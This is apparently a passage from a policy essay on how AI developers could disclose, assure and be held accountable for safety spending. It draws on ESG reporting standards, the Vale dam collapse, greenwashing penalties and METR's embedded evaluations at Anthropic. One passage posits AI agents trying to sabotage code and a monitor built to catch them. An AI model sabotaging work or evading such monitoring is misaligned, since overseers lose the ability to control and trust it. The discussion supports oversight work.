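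Other parts of the standards would be more useful. S1 forbids companies from combining information in a way that hides something material. The Illustrative Guidance gives the example of an oil and gas company that faces strict new methane rules and decides to report methane separately from its other emissions. Under the same principle, an AI developer whose reported safety spending was mostly content moderation might have to say so, if knowing this would change how investors valued the company.

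S2 also lets a company omit a figure for the financial effect of a single climate risk if it can't identify that effect separately. The company must then explain why, name the lines in its accounts that are likely to be affected, and give a combined figure unless that would not be useful. This rule covers financial effects rather than capital deployment, but an AI standard could borrow the duty to explain. A developer that reported instruction training on a separate line, as the Taxonomy requires for gas, would then have to say why it couldn't divide the cost.

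### Investors and everyone else

The ISSB uses financial materiality, and S2 explicitly excludes climate risks that could not reasonably be expected to affect a company's prospects. Critics object that this can leave out serious harm to other people.

The financial test's main advantage is that it produces information somebody will use. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* explains that the board wrote the standard because users of financial reports had asked for more consistent, comparable and verifiable information. Investors who dislike what they read can sell their shares or vote against directors, and if a company misleads them, they can complain to a securities regulator, as Global Witness did about Shell. People who live near a refinery usually have no comparable right to challenge a misleading report.

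Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) take this view of AI in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. They would base disclosure duties on consequential effects on a company's operations, customers or financial results rather than on technical thresholds, because legislators and courts already understand such effects. But a financial focus does not guarantee candour. They examined more than 7,800 AI-related filings of Form 8-K, which American companies use to announce significant events, and found about two thirds overwhelmingly positive. Some of this is to be expected, since companies also use the form to announce good news such as new partnerships.

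Defenders of the financial test can also argue that harming others tends to cost the company money. Partnership on AI's *Companies are Using AI More Than Ever* makes this point about privacy, bias and safety, which matter to society and may also matter to investors. A company whose model leaks medical records, for example, can face lawsuits and lose customers.

The argument is weakest for the largest harms, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If an AI developer worth $1 trillion had a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that did $100 trillion of damage, the expected loss to the public would be $1 trillion. The expected loss to shareholders would be at most $10 billion, even if the accident were certain to bankrupt the company. Spending $50 billion to remove the risk would therefore be well worth it for the public but a bad investment for shareholders. Many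 shareholders would also suffer from the accident in other ways, but S2 covers only effects on the company's prospects.

A 1 per cent chance of bankruptcy is still important to investors, so the developer would probably have to disclose the risk under either test. The tests are more likely to disagree about how much detail it owes on what it does to reduce that risk. They also give different answers for different kinds of safety work:

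| Safety work | Financial materiality | Impact materiality |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that keep a customer's chatbot polite | Likely, if customers would otherwise leave | Weak |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Strong, because they are valuable property | Strong, if thieves could misuse the model |
| Research on whether future models will deceive people | Uncertain, because any return is distant | Strong |
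| Safety methods given away to competitors | Weak, and perhaps a cost to explain | Strong |

The financial test therefore tends to favour safety work that a company would pay for anyway. S2 also covers the long term, so a developer couldn't dismiss research on future models just because it would take years to pay off. But each company can define "long term" for itself as long as it explains the definition, so a developer could choose three years.

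The amount could also be too small to matter to investors. If research takes between a quarter and three quarters of Anthropic's computing bill, and 6 per cent of research computing spending goes to safety, then safety accounts for between 1.5 and 4.5 per cent of the whole bill. Anthropic could reasonably argue that investors don't need a separate line for it. Under impact materiality, the decision would depend on how much harm the work might prevent, whatever its share of the bill.

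American investors have asked for more information about AI, but mostly financial information. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance on disclosing how AI affects the company itself. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) says the advice may be unlikely to lead to rules.

### Adding AI to the existing standards

None of the main standards has a topic for AI, so companies must decide how to fit it in. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, researchers and campaigners, has studied how they do this and proposed a remedy.

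Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell reviewed the formal reports of 25 technology companies and 25 other companies for *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a study Partnership on AI published in November 2025. They read more than 200 documents available by the end of July 2025, including financial reports, sustainability reports and AI policies. They counted a topic as covered if a company used relevant language about it, however vague, and gave companies the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases.

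The companies wrote most about threats to themselves. Of the 50 companies, 84 per cent mentioned the risk of breaking laws on technology and 80 per cent mentioned security breaches or system failures. Only 32 per cent mentioned effects on workers, and 6 per cent mentioned effects on national or global security. This is roughly what we would expect under the financial test, although companies also wrote about some harms to others, such as bias (64 per cent).

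The study's closest finding on safety spending was that 48 per cent of the technology companies, but only 8 per cent of the others, mentioned increased costs from deploying AI responsibly. All of these mentions were in reports for investors, and none were in sustainability or AI reports. Companies seem to have presented the cost of responsible AI to shareholders as a threat to profits, while leaving it out of reports for readers who might have welcomed it. The study recorded only whether a company mentioned these costs, so the percentages don't show how many gave an amount.

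The companies rarely gave numbers. Almost everything they published about AI's effects on people consisted of principles, policies and descriptions of programmes. Some companies mentioned in their formal reports that they publish model cards, but left out the cards' findings. An investor who read only the annual report could therefore miss the most detailed safety information a developer publishes.

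Allison-Hope and colleagues acknowledge that their study is meant to be directional rather than precise. They did not choose the 50 companies at random, and they did not name them, so outsiders cannot easily check their decisions. Their percentages are a better guide to which topics companies prefer than to how many companies worldwide cover each one.

Partnership on AI published its remedy, the draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, in July 2026. The draft uses the ISSB's four-part structure and lists points a company could cover when reporting on AI under the ISSB, European or GRI standards, rather than creating a new standard. For instance, a bank that already reports under S1 could use the draft to decide what to write about an AI system that approves loans. Each company applies the materiality test in its own standard, so the draft leaves the dispute over materiality open.

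In the part on managing risks, a company should consider disclosing "the resources (people, budget, and time)" that it allocates to assessing, managing and disclosing AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. The draft does not specify whether to give an amount, which costs to include or what total to compare them with. A company could address the point by publishing a detailed budget or by writing that it has a dedicated team with appropriate funding.

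The draft's metrics section does list financial figures, but these are the revenue, operating costs and capital spending of AI systems in general. A developer could report spending $30 billion on computing power without disclosing how much of it went to safety.

One question in the draft comes closer to requiring a safety figure by suggesting that companies consider how they calculate the return on investment for responsible AI, for example from costs avoided or revenue protected. To calculate a return, a company has to know what it spent. If it claims that a $20 million safety programme avoided $30 million in losses, readers can ask what the $20 million covered. But a company can describe its method without publishing any numbers, and the method would undervalue research that mainly benefits the public.

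Partnership on AI has good reasons for leaving this open. It wrote the draft for every industry, and a ratio that suits a developer of large models would mean little for a supermarket that uses AI to order vegetables. Partnership on AI also warns in the draft that measures of AI's effects are still early and that numbers alone may not be material. A premature standard could lock in a bad definition, which is what Berg, Jay and colleagues feared for ESG ratings.

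These reasons are less persuasive for the few companies that build the most capable models. They do similar work, use similar chips and can already sort their computing jobs by purpose, as Anthropic has done. The SASB standards offer a way to treat them separately, since each standard sets measures for a single industry. A standard for AI developers could define the safety share of research computing and require them to disclose it, while the supermarket continued to describe its resources in words. S2 already requires companies to refer to the industry guidance and consider whether it applies to them. However, a developer could decide that the measure was not material to investors and leave it out, so a standard that relied on financial materiality alone might still not produce the figure.

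## Independent assurance, and the Brumadinho dam

Even if a standard made AI developers publish their safety share, outsiders would still have to trust each developer to sort its own computing jobs and add them up correctly. Companies that report on sustainability can hire an independent practitioner to check their figures. How much this protects readers depends on who chooses the practitioner, which records the practitioner sees and which claim they check. The Brumadinho dam in Brazil had a certificate of stability when it collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people.

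### The assurance standards

In the early 2000s, practitioners began to use two standards for this work. AccountAbility, a standards organisation and consultancy, wrote AA1000 for checking whether a company has listened to the people it affects and responded to their concerns. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) produced ISAE 3000, a general standard for checking information other than historical financial accounts. A practitioner checking a brewery's water report under AA1000 might ask whether the brewery had consulted the farmers downstream, while one using ISAE 3000 could concentrate on whether it had measured the water correctly.

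The IAASB has since written a standard specifically for sustainability, ISSA 5000, which it issued in November 2024. The standard takes effect for reports on periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). For companies that report by calendar year, the first such period is 2027, so most of the affected reports will appear in 2028.

According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), ISSA 5000 applies to all assurance of sustainability information, whether the reporting is voluntary or required by law. It absorbs a separate standard on greenhouse-gas statements, while ISAE 3000 remains in use for other subjects. Practitioners don't have to be accountants. The accompanying ethics rules are "profession agnostic", according to the accounting firm RSM, so an engineering firm could do the work if it met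 the same requirements on ethics and quality control.

An AI developer's safety share would probably fall under ISSA 5000 if the developer put the figure in a sustainability report, and under ISAE 3000 if it treated the figure as something else. Either standard would work, because under both the practitioner checks information against criteria that somebody else has written. AI developers still need those criteria, but they don't need to wait for a new assurance standard.

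### Checking a spending figure

Suppose an AI developer reports that 6 per cent of its research computing in 2027 went to safety. The figure comes from 60 million chip-hours out of 1,000 million, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The developer asks an accounting firm to assure the figure.

The firm should accept the engagement only if the developer's criteria are suitable. Above all, two competent people who apply them to the same records should get nearly the same answer. "Work that supports our safety mission" fails this test because almost any project could qualify. A much better rule counts a job only if its approved project description names a listed risk as the main thing the job will reduce, although the firm would also want a rule for mixed-purpose work. Even clear criteria can be unsuitable, because if they left half the capability jobs out of the total, everyone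 would calculate the same inflated safety share.

The firm then decides how large an error must be to matter to readers, a threshold practitioners call materiality. Suppose it chooses 5 per cent of the safety total, or 3 million chip-hours. It would then accept the figure if the true amount were between 57 million and 63 million chip-hours, which is 5.7 to 6.3 per cent of research computing.

Next, the firm finds out where the number comes from. At this developer, a scheduling program automatically records how many chips each job used and for how long. The researcher who starts the job picks its purpose from a menu. The purpose is the weak point, because researchers may choose in a hurry and their choices may go unchecked. The menu might also fill in "safety" by default for everyone on the safety team, even when they are helping to train a commercial model.

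How hard the firm looks for such errors depends on the level of assurance. The procedures below are examples, because the practitioner chooses procedures to suit the risks.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose labels | Ask staff how they choose them | Also test whether staff follow the rules |
| Safety total | Compare the months and ask about odd ones | Read the project files for a large sample of jobs and sort them again |
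| Research total | Compare it with last year's | Match the job records to invoices for chips |
| Conclusion | Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the 6 per cent is materially misstated | In our opinion, the 6 per cent is fairly stated in all material respects |

Suppose the developer has paid for reasonable assurance. The firm draws 200 jobs labelled as safety, with larger jobs more likely to be drawn, and finds that 16 of them (8 per cent) mainly improved capabilities. At that rate, the developer's 60 million chip-hours would be overstated by 4.8 million, more than the 3 million the firm was willing to accept. With only 200 jobs, the true error rate could be roughly 5 to 12 per cent, so the firm might test more. If the result held up, the developer could correct its figure to 5.5 per cent and receive a clean conclusion.

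Under limited assurance, the firm might never have opened those project files. It could then have honestly reported that nothing had come to its attention, and the developer would have published the 6 per cent figure.

If a developer refused to make the correction, the firm would have to modify its conclusion, stating either that the figure is fair except for the mislabelled jobs or that it is wrong as a whole. If the developer withheld the job records, the firm could decline to reach any conclusion. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes both clean and modified examples among its eight model reports. A press release that describes a figure only as "independently assured" omits both the kind of conclusion the company received and the level of assurance.

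### Whether assurance improves reports

Most companies that buy sustainability assurance choose the limited kind, which costs less. *GHG Reporting and Impression Management* found that nearly all the audited reports it examined from energy companies departed significantly from GRI's requirements. Those reports might have been even worse without assurance, so measuring its effect would require comparing similar companies with and without it. Even that comparison could overstate the benefit, since companies with good records are probably more willing to let someone inspect them.

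Results are probably weak in part because companies choose what the practitioner checks. A mining company can pay for assurance on its energy and water figures but not on its account of a conflict with villagers. Even if the practitioner checked those figures perfectly, this would not address the omissions Boiral found in the mining and energy reports he studied.

An AI developer could likewise buy assurance for its safety share but not for its incident count. Readers who saw "assured" on the cover might assume that somebody had checked both.

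### The Brumadinho dam

Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, used the Brumadinho dam to hold back mining waste. When the dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, the waste poured into the Paraopeba River. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023), Vale had assured investors that audits of its dams had found no structural problems and that it had received independent declarations of stability. According to the law firm O'Melveny's summary of the case, Vale also claimed in its sustainability disclosures that 100 per cent of its dams were certified as stable and that it followed the "strictest international practices".

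Vale hired the outside firms that assessed its dams. In 2018, one of them declined to certify the Brumadinho dam, and TÜV SÜD, a German testing and inspection company, certified it.

The SEC sued Vale in April 2022. NYU Law's database of enforcement cases quotes the main allegations, which were that Vale

- knowingly used unreliable laboratory data to obtain declarations that the dam was stable;
- concealed important information from its dam safety auditors;
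- disregarded best practices and minimum safety standards;
- removed auditors and firms that threatened its ability to obtain the declarations;
- made false and misleading statements to investors.

The SEC also alleged that Vale had known since at least 2003 that the dam was dangerously fragile (Cooley PubCo, 2023) and that it had suppressed findings from its own experts (Shearman, *Brazilian Mining Company To Pay $55.9 Million To Settle SEC Charges*).

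Vale had vowed to fight the lawsuit but agreed in March 2023 to pay $55.9 million. This included a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in disgorgement (surrendered gains) and interest, according to Appel (2023). The deal needed a court's approval. Beech (2023) reported for Reuters that Vale settled without admitting or denying the SEC's claims. The SEC also agreed not to oppose Vale's request to dismiss the allegations of intentional fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023).

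The settlement therefore doesn't establish that Vale knowingly cheated its auditors. But even if every allegation about Vale's conduct was wrong, an outside firm certified the dam as stable, and it collapsed within months.

The statement that 100 per cent of the dams were certified could have been accurate. An assurance practitioner asked to check it would have requested a certificate for each dam and checked the certificates against a list of Vale's dams. If none was missing, the practitioner could have given even reasonable assurance without visiting a dam. That assurance would have covered only whether the stability certificates existed, not whether the dams were stable.

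The engineers who did assess stability depended on Vale for information. If the laboratory data was unreliable, as the SEC alleged, an engineer could have calculated everything correctly and still reached the wrong answer. A practitioner who checks AI safety spending is in a similar position if the developer supplies the purpose labels, so the stronger tests go back to the project files.

Vale's power to choose its certifiers is also a problem, even if all of them are honest. Suppose three firms each have an independent 20 per cent chance of mistakenly approving an unsafe dam. An owner who can ask all three has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one certificate (1 − 0.8³), and investors would see the certificate but not any refusals.

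AI developers could reduce this problem by agreeing to announce when an evaluator leaves or refuses to sign, and why. American listed companies already have to disclose a change of financial auditor and certain disagreements that came before it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have. Within days, outside experts replied by setting conditions for such work in a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

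Anthropic announced the first detailed arrangement on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic does sometimes share architecture after an internal review, but worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

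Other evaluators have less freedom:

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
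| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Still under discussion in October | Still under discussion in October |
| OpenAI's evaluators | To be agreed before each assessment | To be agreed before each assessment | OpenAI redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose major redactions |

Evaluators' right to publish was hard to win. Amodei had promised that they could publish key findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It accepts that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.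 OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

METR is more independent of Anthropic than Vale's certifiers were of Vale in one respect, which is that it takes no payment for its evaluations. It relies on donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Clubic reports that Anthropic also requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR can't lose a fee by publishing bad news, but it could lose its access, which matters a great deal because its work is studying AI models.

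Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. It compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. But a bank can't replace an examiner it finds too strict, because the regulator appoints the examiners. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

Someone other than management could make the choice at Anthropic too. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect some of the company's directors, may request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). A review requested by the trust would be a modest improvement, because the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

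Some measures that companies have considered to protect trade secrets could weaken the evaluations. The Indian Express reports that one option was to have company employees observe the evaluators. Staff who doubted that a project was really safety research might then keep quiet, and METR has asked to interview staff privately. Another option was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would make leaks less likely, but no evaluator could then compare how two developers label the same kind of job. Readers would want that comparison if one developer reported 6 per cent and the other 10.

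None of these arrangements is yet an assurance engagement on safety spending. Anthropic comes closest, because it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor metrics that include how it divides its computing power. But an evaluator could monitor the safety share every month without reclassifying the computing jobs to check it. To assure the figure, the evaluator would need to check it against written criteria and publish a conclusion.

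### What METR has checked so far

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more like assurance, because Anthropic makes a written claim and METR then examines the support for it. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report that covers the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to change its public report after the exchange, much as a company corrects a figure during an assurance engagement.

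Scripps News reports that METR examined the public and private versions of the August risk report in the autumn and concluded that the public one "overall understates" how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer can do both because a conclusion may be right even if the argument for it is poor.

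METR went further in its separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

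The study shows why asking staff is a weak test. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. A practitioner who gives limited assurance on a safety share might rely heavily on similar answers about how staff label their jobs.

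The study also shows that two figures can differ without either being wrong. Anthropic had published a speedup of 1.7 times, while METR's comparable estimate was 1.9 times because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Criteria for a safety share would have to state whether research on unreleased models counts, or readers could mistake a difference in scope for an error.

Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. Financial auditors don't publish their evidence either. They see a company's contracts and bank records, then release a short opinion. But readers of that opinion know which accounting rules the company had to follow and which auditing standards the auditor used, and an auditor who does the work badly can lose their licence or face a lawsuit. METR's readers have far fewer of these assurances, so they lose more when the evidence is hidden.

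This is encouraging for safety spending, because criteria could replace some of the missing evidence. Anthropic considers information about its computing power commercially sensitive, according to Infobae, and might never let an evaluator publish the total. But a practitioner could check the total in private and publish a conclusion on the percentage, measured against public rules. Readers would then know whether the 6 per cent was right without being told how many chips Anthropic has.

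METR has probably already seen some of the records this would require. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that judgement depended on data about Anthropic's computing. But it set out to measure the speed of progress and AI's contribution to it, so it did not need to check how much computing power went to safety. No outside evaluator appears to have published a check of the 6 per cent.

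### Whether the figure is right and whether the spending works

A practitioner can check whether a safety share is right mostly by using records. An accounting firm could test the total and the calculations, and hire AI researchers to help classify doubtful projects. METR might be better at classifying projects but worse at checking the figures, so a joint team would make sense.

Even perfect records of chip-hours can't show whether the spending makes AI systems safer. Evaluators can sometimes test a more specific claim about results. Suppose a developer claims that the monitoring system it built with its safety budget catches at least 95 per cent of attempts by its AI agents to sabotage code. An evaluator could plant 1,000 realistic attempts and count how many the system catches. If it catches 970, that is good evidence for the claim, as long as the planted attempts resemble what a dangerous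 model would try. For research on models that don't exist yet, there may be no such test to run, and the evaluator could offer only an expert judgement of whether the work is promising.

Developers have a reason to blur the two questions, since "our safety programme has been independently verified" sounds better than "an accountant has confirmed that our safety programme used 6 per cent of research computing". The practitioner can make this harder by stating in the conclusion that it covers the calculation of the percentage and not the safety of the models. Readers of Vale's sustainability reports would have benefited from a similar statement that whoever counted the certificates had not inspected the dams.

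## Penalties for misleading claims, from green funds to AI washing

An AI developer that publishes a safety figure without assurance still takes a legal risk if the figure misleads people. Regulators have penalised companies for exaggerating how green they are, and they tend to succeed when a company has made a specific claim that its own records contradict. Investment funds are the clearest examples, because a regulator can check a fund's promise to avoid coal against the shares it owns.

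### DWS and "ESG integration"

DWS, an asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, told investors in its annual report for 2020 that €459 billion, more than half of the money it managed, had gone through "ESG integration", a process that grades companies on ESG criteria to warn fund managers of risks. An internal assessment a month earlier had found that "only a small fraction of the investment platform applies ESG integration", according to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Fox Business as *Fired executive says Deutsche Bank’s DWS overstated sustainable-investing efforts*.

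Desiree Fixler, the company's sustainability chief, said she had objected to the figure before publication. DWS fired her the day before the report came out. The company stood by the report, which KPMG had audited, and said an outside investigation had found no substance to her allegations. Fixler later lost a case against DWS in a Frankfurt labour court, according to Morningstar's *DWS and the Global Crackdown on Greenwashing*. That case was about her dismissal, so it didn't settle whether the €459 billion figure was misleading.

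The annual report and the internal assessment could both have been accurate, because DWS used a very broad definition. In a 2021 rebuttal, DWS said it called a strategy "ESG integrated" if it was actively managed and ESG data covered more than 90 per cent of the portfolio. A fund could meet this test even if its manager never looked at the data. DWS had published the definition on page 90 of the annual report and listed its dedicated ESG funds separately. By mid-2021 it counted only €70.1 billion as ESG assets, under a revised classification.

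The data could also mislead managers who did look at it. DWS's rating tool gave Wirecard, a German payments company, the second-highest grade for business ethics. Wirecard kept that grade until after it collapsed in June 2020, when it admitted that more than $2 billion of its cash didn't exist. DWS said the grade came from industry-standard data from third parties.

### What the regulators proved

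The US penalty concerned a narrower claim than the €459 billion figure. DWS's American subsidiary had told clients that it required its analysts to consider important ESG factors in their research and recommendations. In a magazine article that the subsidiary paid for, a senior manager said that every DWS investment team used the rating tool to make decisions. The company's own marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the article ran without the correction, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023).

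The best evidence came from an internal check in late 2020, when DWS staff sampled that year's research notes and found that only about 54 per cent of those on shares and 21 per cent of those on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. Some senior portfolio managers didn't know about the ESG policy or weren't sure that it applied to them. DWS nevertheless left the policy on its website and the article online.

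These percentages don't show how many analysts ignored ESG. Until September 2021, the template for research notes had no required field for it, so an analyst could have considered a company's pollution and written nothing down. In its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements*, DWS stressed that the SEC had not found that its staff failed to consider ESG, only that the company lacked procedures to show it consistently. The SEC didn't have to show that analysts ignored ESG, because it had charged DWS with misleading clients about its controls and needed to show only negligence. DWS paid $19 million without admitting or denying the findings. It paid another $6 million over money-laundering controls on the same day, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), so the $25 million in headlines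 covers two unrelated cases.

An AI developer that says it reviews every research project for safety could face the same difficulty. If its project forms have no place to record the review, it may be unable to defend the claim even if the claim is true.

Prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS €25 million in April 2025 over advertising from 2020 to 2023, including the claims that DWS was a "leader" in ESG and that ESG was "an integral part of our DNA", according to AFP's *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). Their initial suspicion was broader. When they raided its offices in 2022, they said there were signs that DWS considered ESG factors in only a minority of investments, contrary to its funds' sales prospectuses, according to IPE. Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025) notes that the prosecutors looked into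 the same behaviour as the SEC. DWS (2025) described their finding as a "negligent infringement" and conceded that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant".

Neither penalty was large for a company of this size. The American subsidiary managed about $70 billion in mutual funds and similar accounts at the end of 2021, excluding its dedicated ESG funds. If it charged fees of 0.5 per cent (an invented figure), it would collect $350 million a year, enough to cover the SEC's $19 million penalty in about 20 days. DWS's chief executive also resigned over the case in June 2022, calling the allegations a burden. For an AI developer with billions of dollars in revenue, the embarrassment of being found to have made misleading claims could likewise matter more than the fine.

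### Three Australian funds

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial markets, has won three greenwashing cases in the Federal Court. Two concerned superannuation (pension) funds and one concerned a bond fund.

| Company | Claim | Contradicting fact | Penalty (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | Seven "Sustainable Plus" options excluded fossil fuels such as coal, alcohol and gambling | Six of the seven held companies from the excluded industries | $11.3 million |
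| Vanguard | An "ethically conscious" bond fund screened out issuers in fossil fuels and other industries | Nobody had researched or screened about 74 per cent of the fund by value | $12.9 million |
| Active Super | The fund had eliminated gambling, coal mining and tar sands, and Russia was "out" | It held SkyCity, Whitehaven Coal, Shell and Gazprom | $10.5 million |

In the simplest case, Mercer promised to keep excluding companies involved in fossil fuels, alcohol production and gambling. But one of its investment options held up to 15 companies that dealt in fossil fuels, 15 that produced alcohol and 19 involved in gambling, including BHP, Heineken and Caesar's Entertainment (ASIC, 2024). The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited* (2024) records that Mercer's own investment policies also permitted these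 holdings, so the court found that Mercer had no reasonable grounds for its promise. Besides the penalty, Mercer had to display a website banner about its false statements for six months.

Vanguard had promised a process, so ASIC could prove its case by showing that Vanguard hadn't carried it out. The 74 per cent is the unscreened share; the share invested in fossil fuels could have been much smaller. The judge said Vanguard had misrepresented the fund's main distinguishing feature (ASIC, 2024). ASIC had asked for $21.6 million, according to the law firm Ashurst. The fund held more than $1 billion in early 2021, so the penalty was at most about 1.3 per cent of its assets, proportionally far more than the SEC's penalty against DWS.

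Active Super was the only one of the three to contest most of ASIC's allegations. It had said there was "No Way" it would invest in gambling. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd* (2024) shows how ASIC turned such slogans into tests it could apply to each holding. For example, ASIC counted a company as a gambling company if gambling produced more than 10 per cent of its revenue, and as a coal miner if coal mining produced at least a third. Some cases were still borderline, and the court had to consider whether lotteries count as gambling.

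The fund argued that members should have read its slogans alongside a detailed investment policy, and that shares held through other funds differed from shares it owned directly. The judge rejected both arguments. An ordinary member who read "No Way" would have no reason to look for exceptions in another document, according to ASIC's *Court finds Active Super made misleading ESG claims in a greenwashing action* (2024). ASIC lost its claims about companies that make tobacco packaging, and about some statements on Russia and tar sands in the policy itself. This suggests that careful wording can protect a company, but only where people will read it. If an AI developer advertised that "6 per cent of our computing power goes to safety" and explained elsewhere that it meant research computing, a court taking the same approach might find the advertisement misleading.

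ASIC could prove these cases because the funds had records of what they owned, and a single investment in an excluded company was enough to break a promise to exclude it. Outsiders can also check what a company does, such as whether SkyCity runs casinos. A developer's reported safety share is much harder to disprove. If an investigator finds one capability project labelled as safety work, the developer can call it an isolated mistake, so the investigator has to check enough projects to show that the total is wrong.

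The judges also blamed poor systems. In the Active Super case, the judge held senior management responsible for the lack of working checks on the fund's claims and noted that the fund had never explained the likely causes, according to ASIC's *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty* (2025). A developer that keeps job records and has someone review them before it publishes a figure would be in a stronger position even if the figure later proved wrong.

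### Boasts and factual claims

American courts generally don't let investors sue over *puffery*, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "We care deeply about safety" is usually puffery. Cases are harder when companies mix such statements with facts.

Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that it put safety first and that its injury rate was better than the industry average. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors sued, alleging that Massey had understated its injuries and concealed serious safety problems. A federal judge refused in 2012 to dismiss the case, *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*. Massey's new owner, Alpha Natural Resources, later settled it for $265 million, so no jury decided whether the injury rates were false.

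Mining companies calculate such a rate as the number of injuries that cause workers to miss work per 200,000 hours worked. If 1,000 miners work two million hours in a year and 30 of them suffer such injuries, the rate is 3. If the company wrongly records 10 of those injuries as too minor to count, the rate falls to 2. Investors can check a number like this against medical and payroll records, and an incorrect one also casts doubt on the company's claim that safety comes first.

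The same distinction applies to what AI developers publish:

| Statement | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Almost none |
| "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" | One model released without the tests |
| "6 per cent of our research computing went to safety" | Enough mislabelled jobs to change the total significantly |
| "We will devote 20 per cent to safety over four years" | No plan to do so when the company made the promise |

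Countries differ on which claims they treat as misleading. An American judge might well have dismissed a claim that ESG is in a company's DNA as puffery, but the Frankfurt prosecutors included it in the case that ended in a €25 million fine.

### Greenhushing and Canada's law

If companies can be penalised for what they say about the environment, their safest course may be to say nothing, which is called *greenhushing*. In a 2022 survey of more than 1,200 companies by South Pole, a climate consultancy, about a quarter said they would not publicise their science-based climate targets. This figure is only a rough guide, because the companies reported their own plans and South Pole sells climate services.

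Fear of greenwashing penalties is also only one explanation for companies' silence about ESG. The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Asset Management Unit Pays €25M Greenwashing Fine* (2025) attributes much of the recent silence in the United States to politicians and activists who attack companies for pursuing ESG goals at all. A company that fears such attacks might stay quiet even if everything it could say were true.

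Canada's experience is more direct evidence of what a strict law can do. In June 2024 it amended its Competition Act to require companies to support claims about the environmental benefits of their business with "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". Penalties could reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, promptly removed the content of its website. In its November 2025 budget, the government said it would drop the requirement for an internationally recognised methodology, along with the right of private parties to bring greenwashing cases under the new provisions. Companies would still have to substantiate their claims.

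A similar rule for AI safety spending would currently be a mistake, because there is no internationally recognised method for calculating it. Anthropic could have avoided the risk of breaking such a rule by not publishing its 6 per cent figure, while developers that had published nothing would have had no claim to withdraw. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, pressure from activists can likewise lead firms with good expected performance to stop disclosing. A better rule would protect a developer that publishes its criteria and follows them in good faith, even if others define safety work differently.

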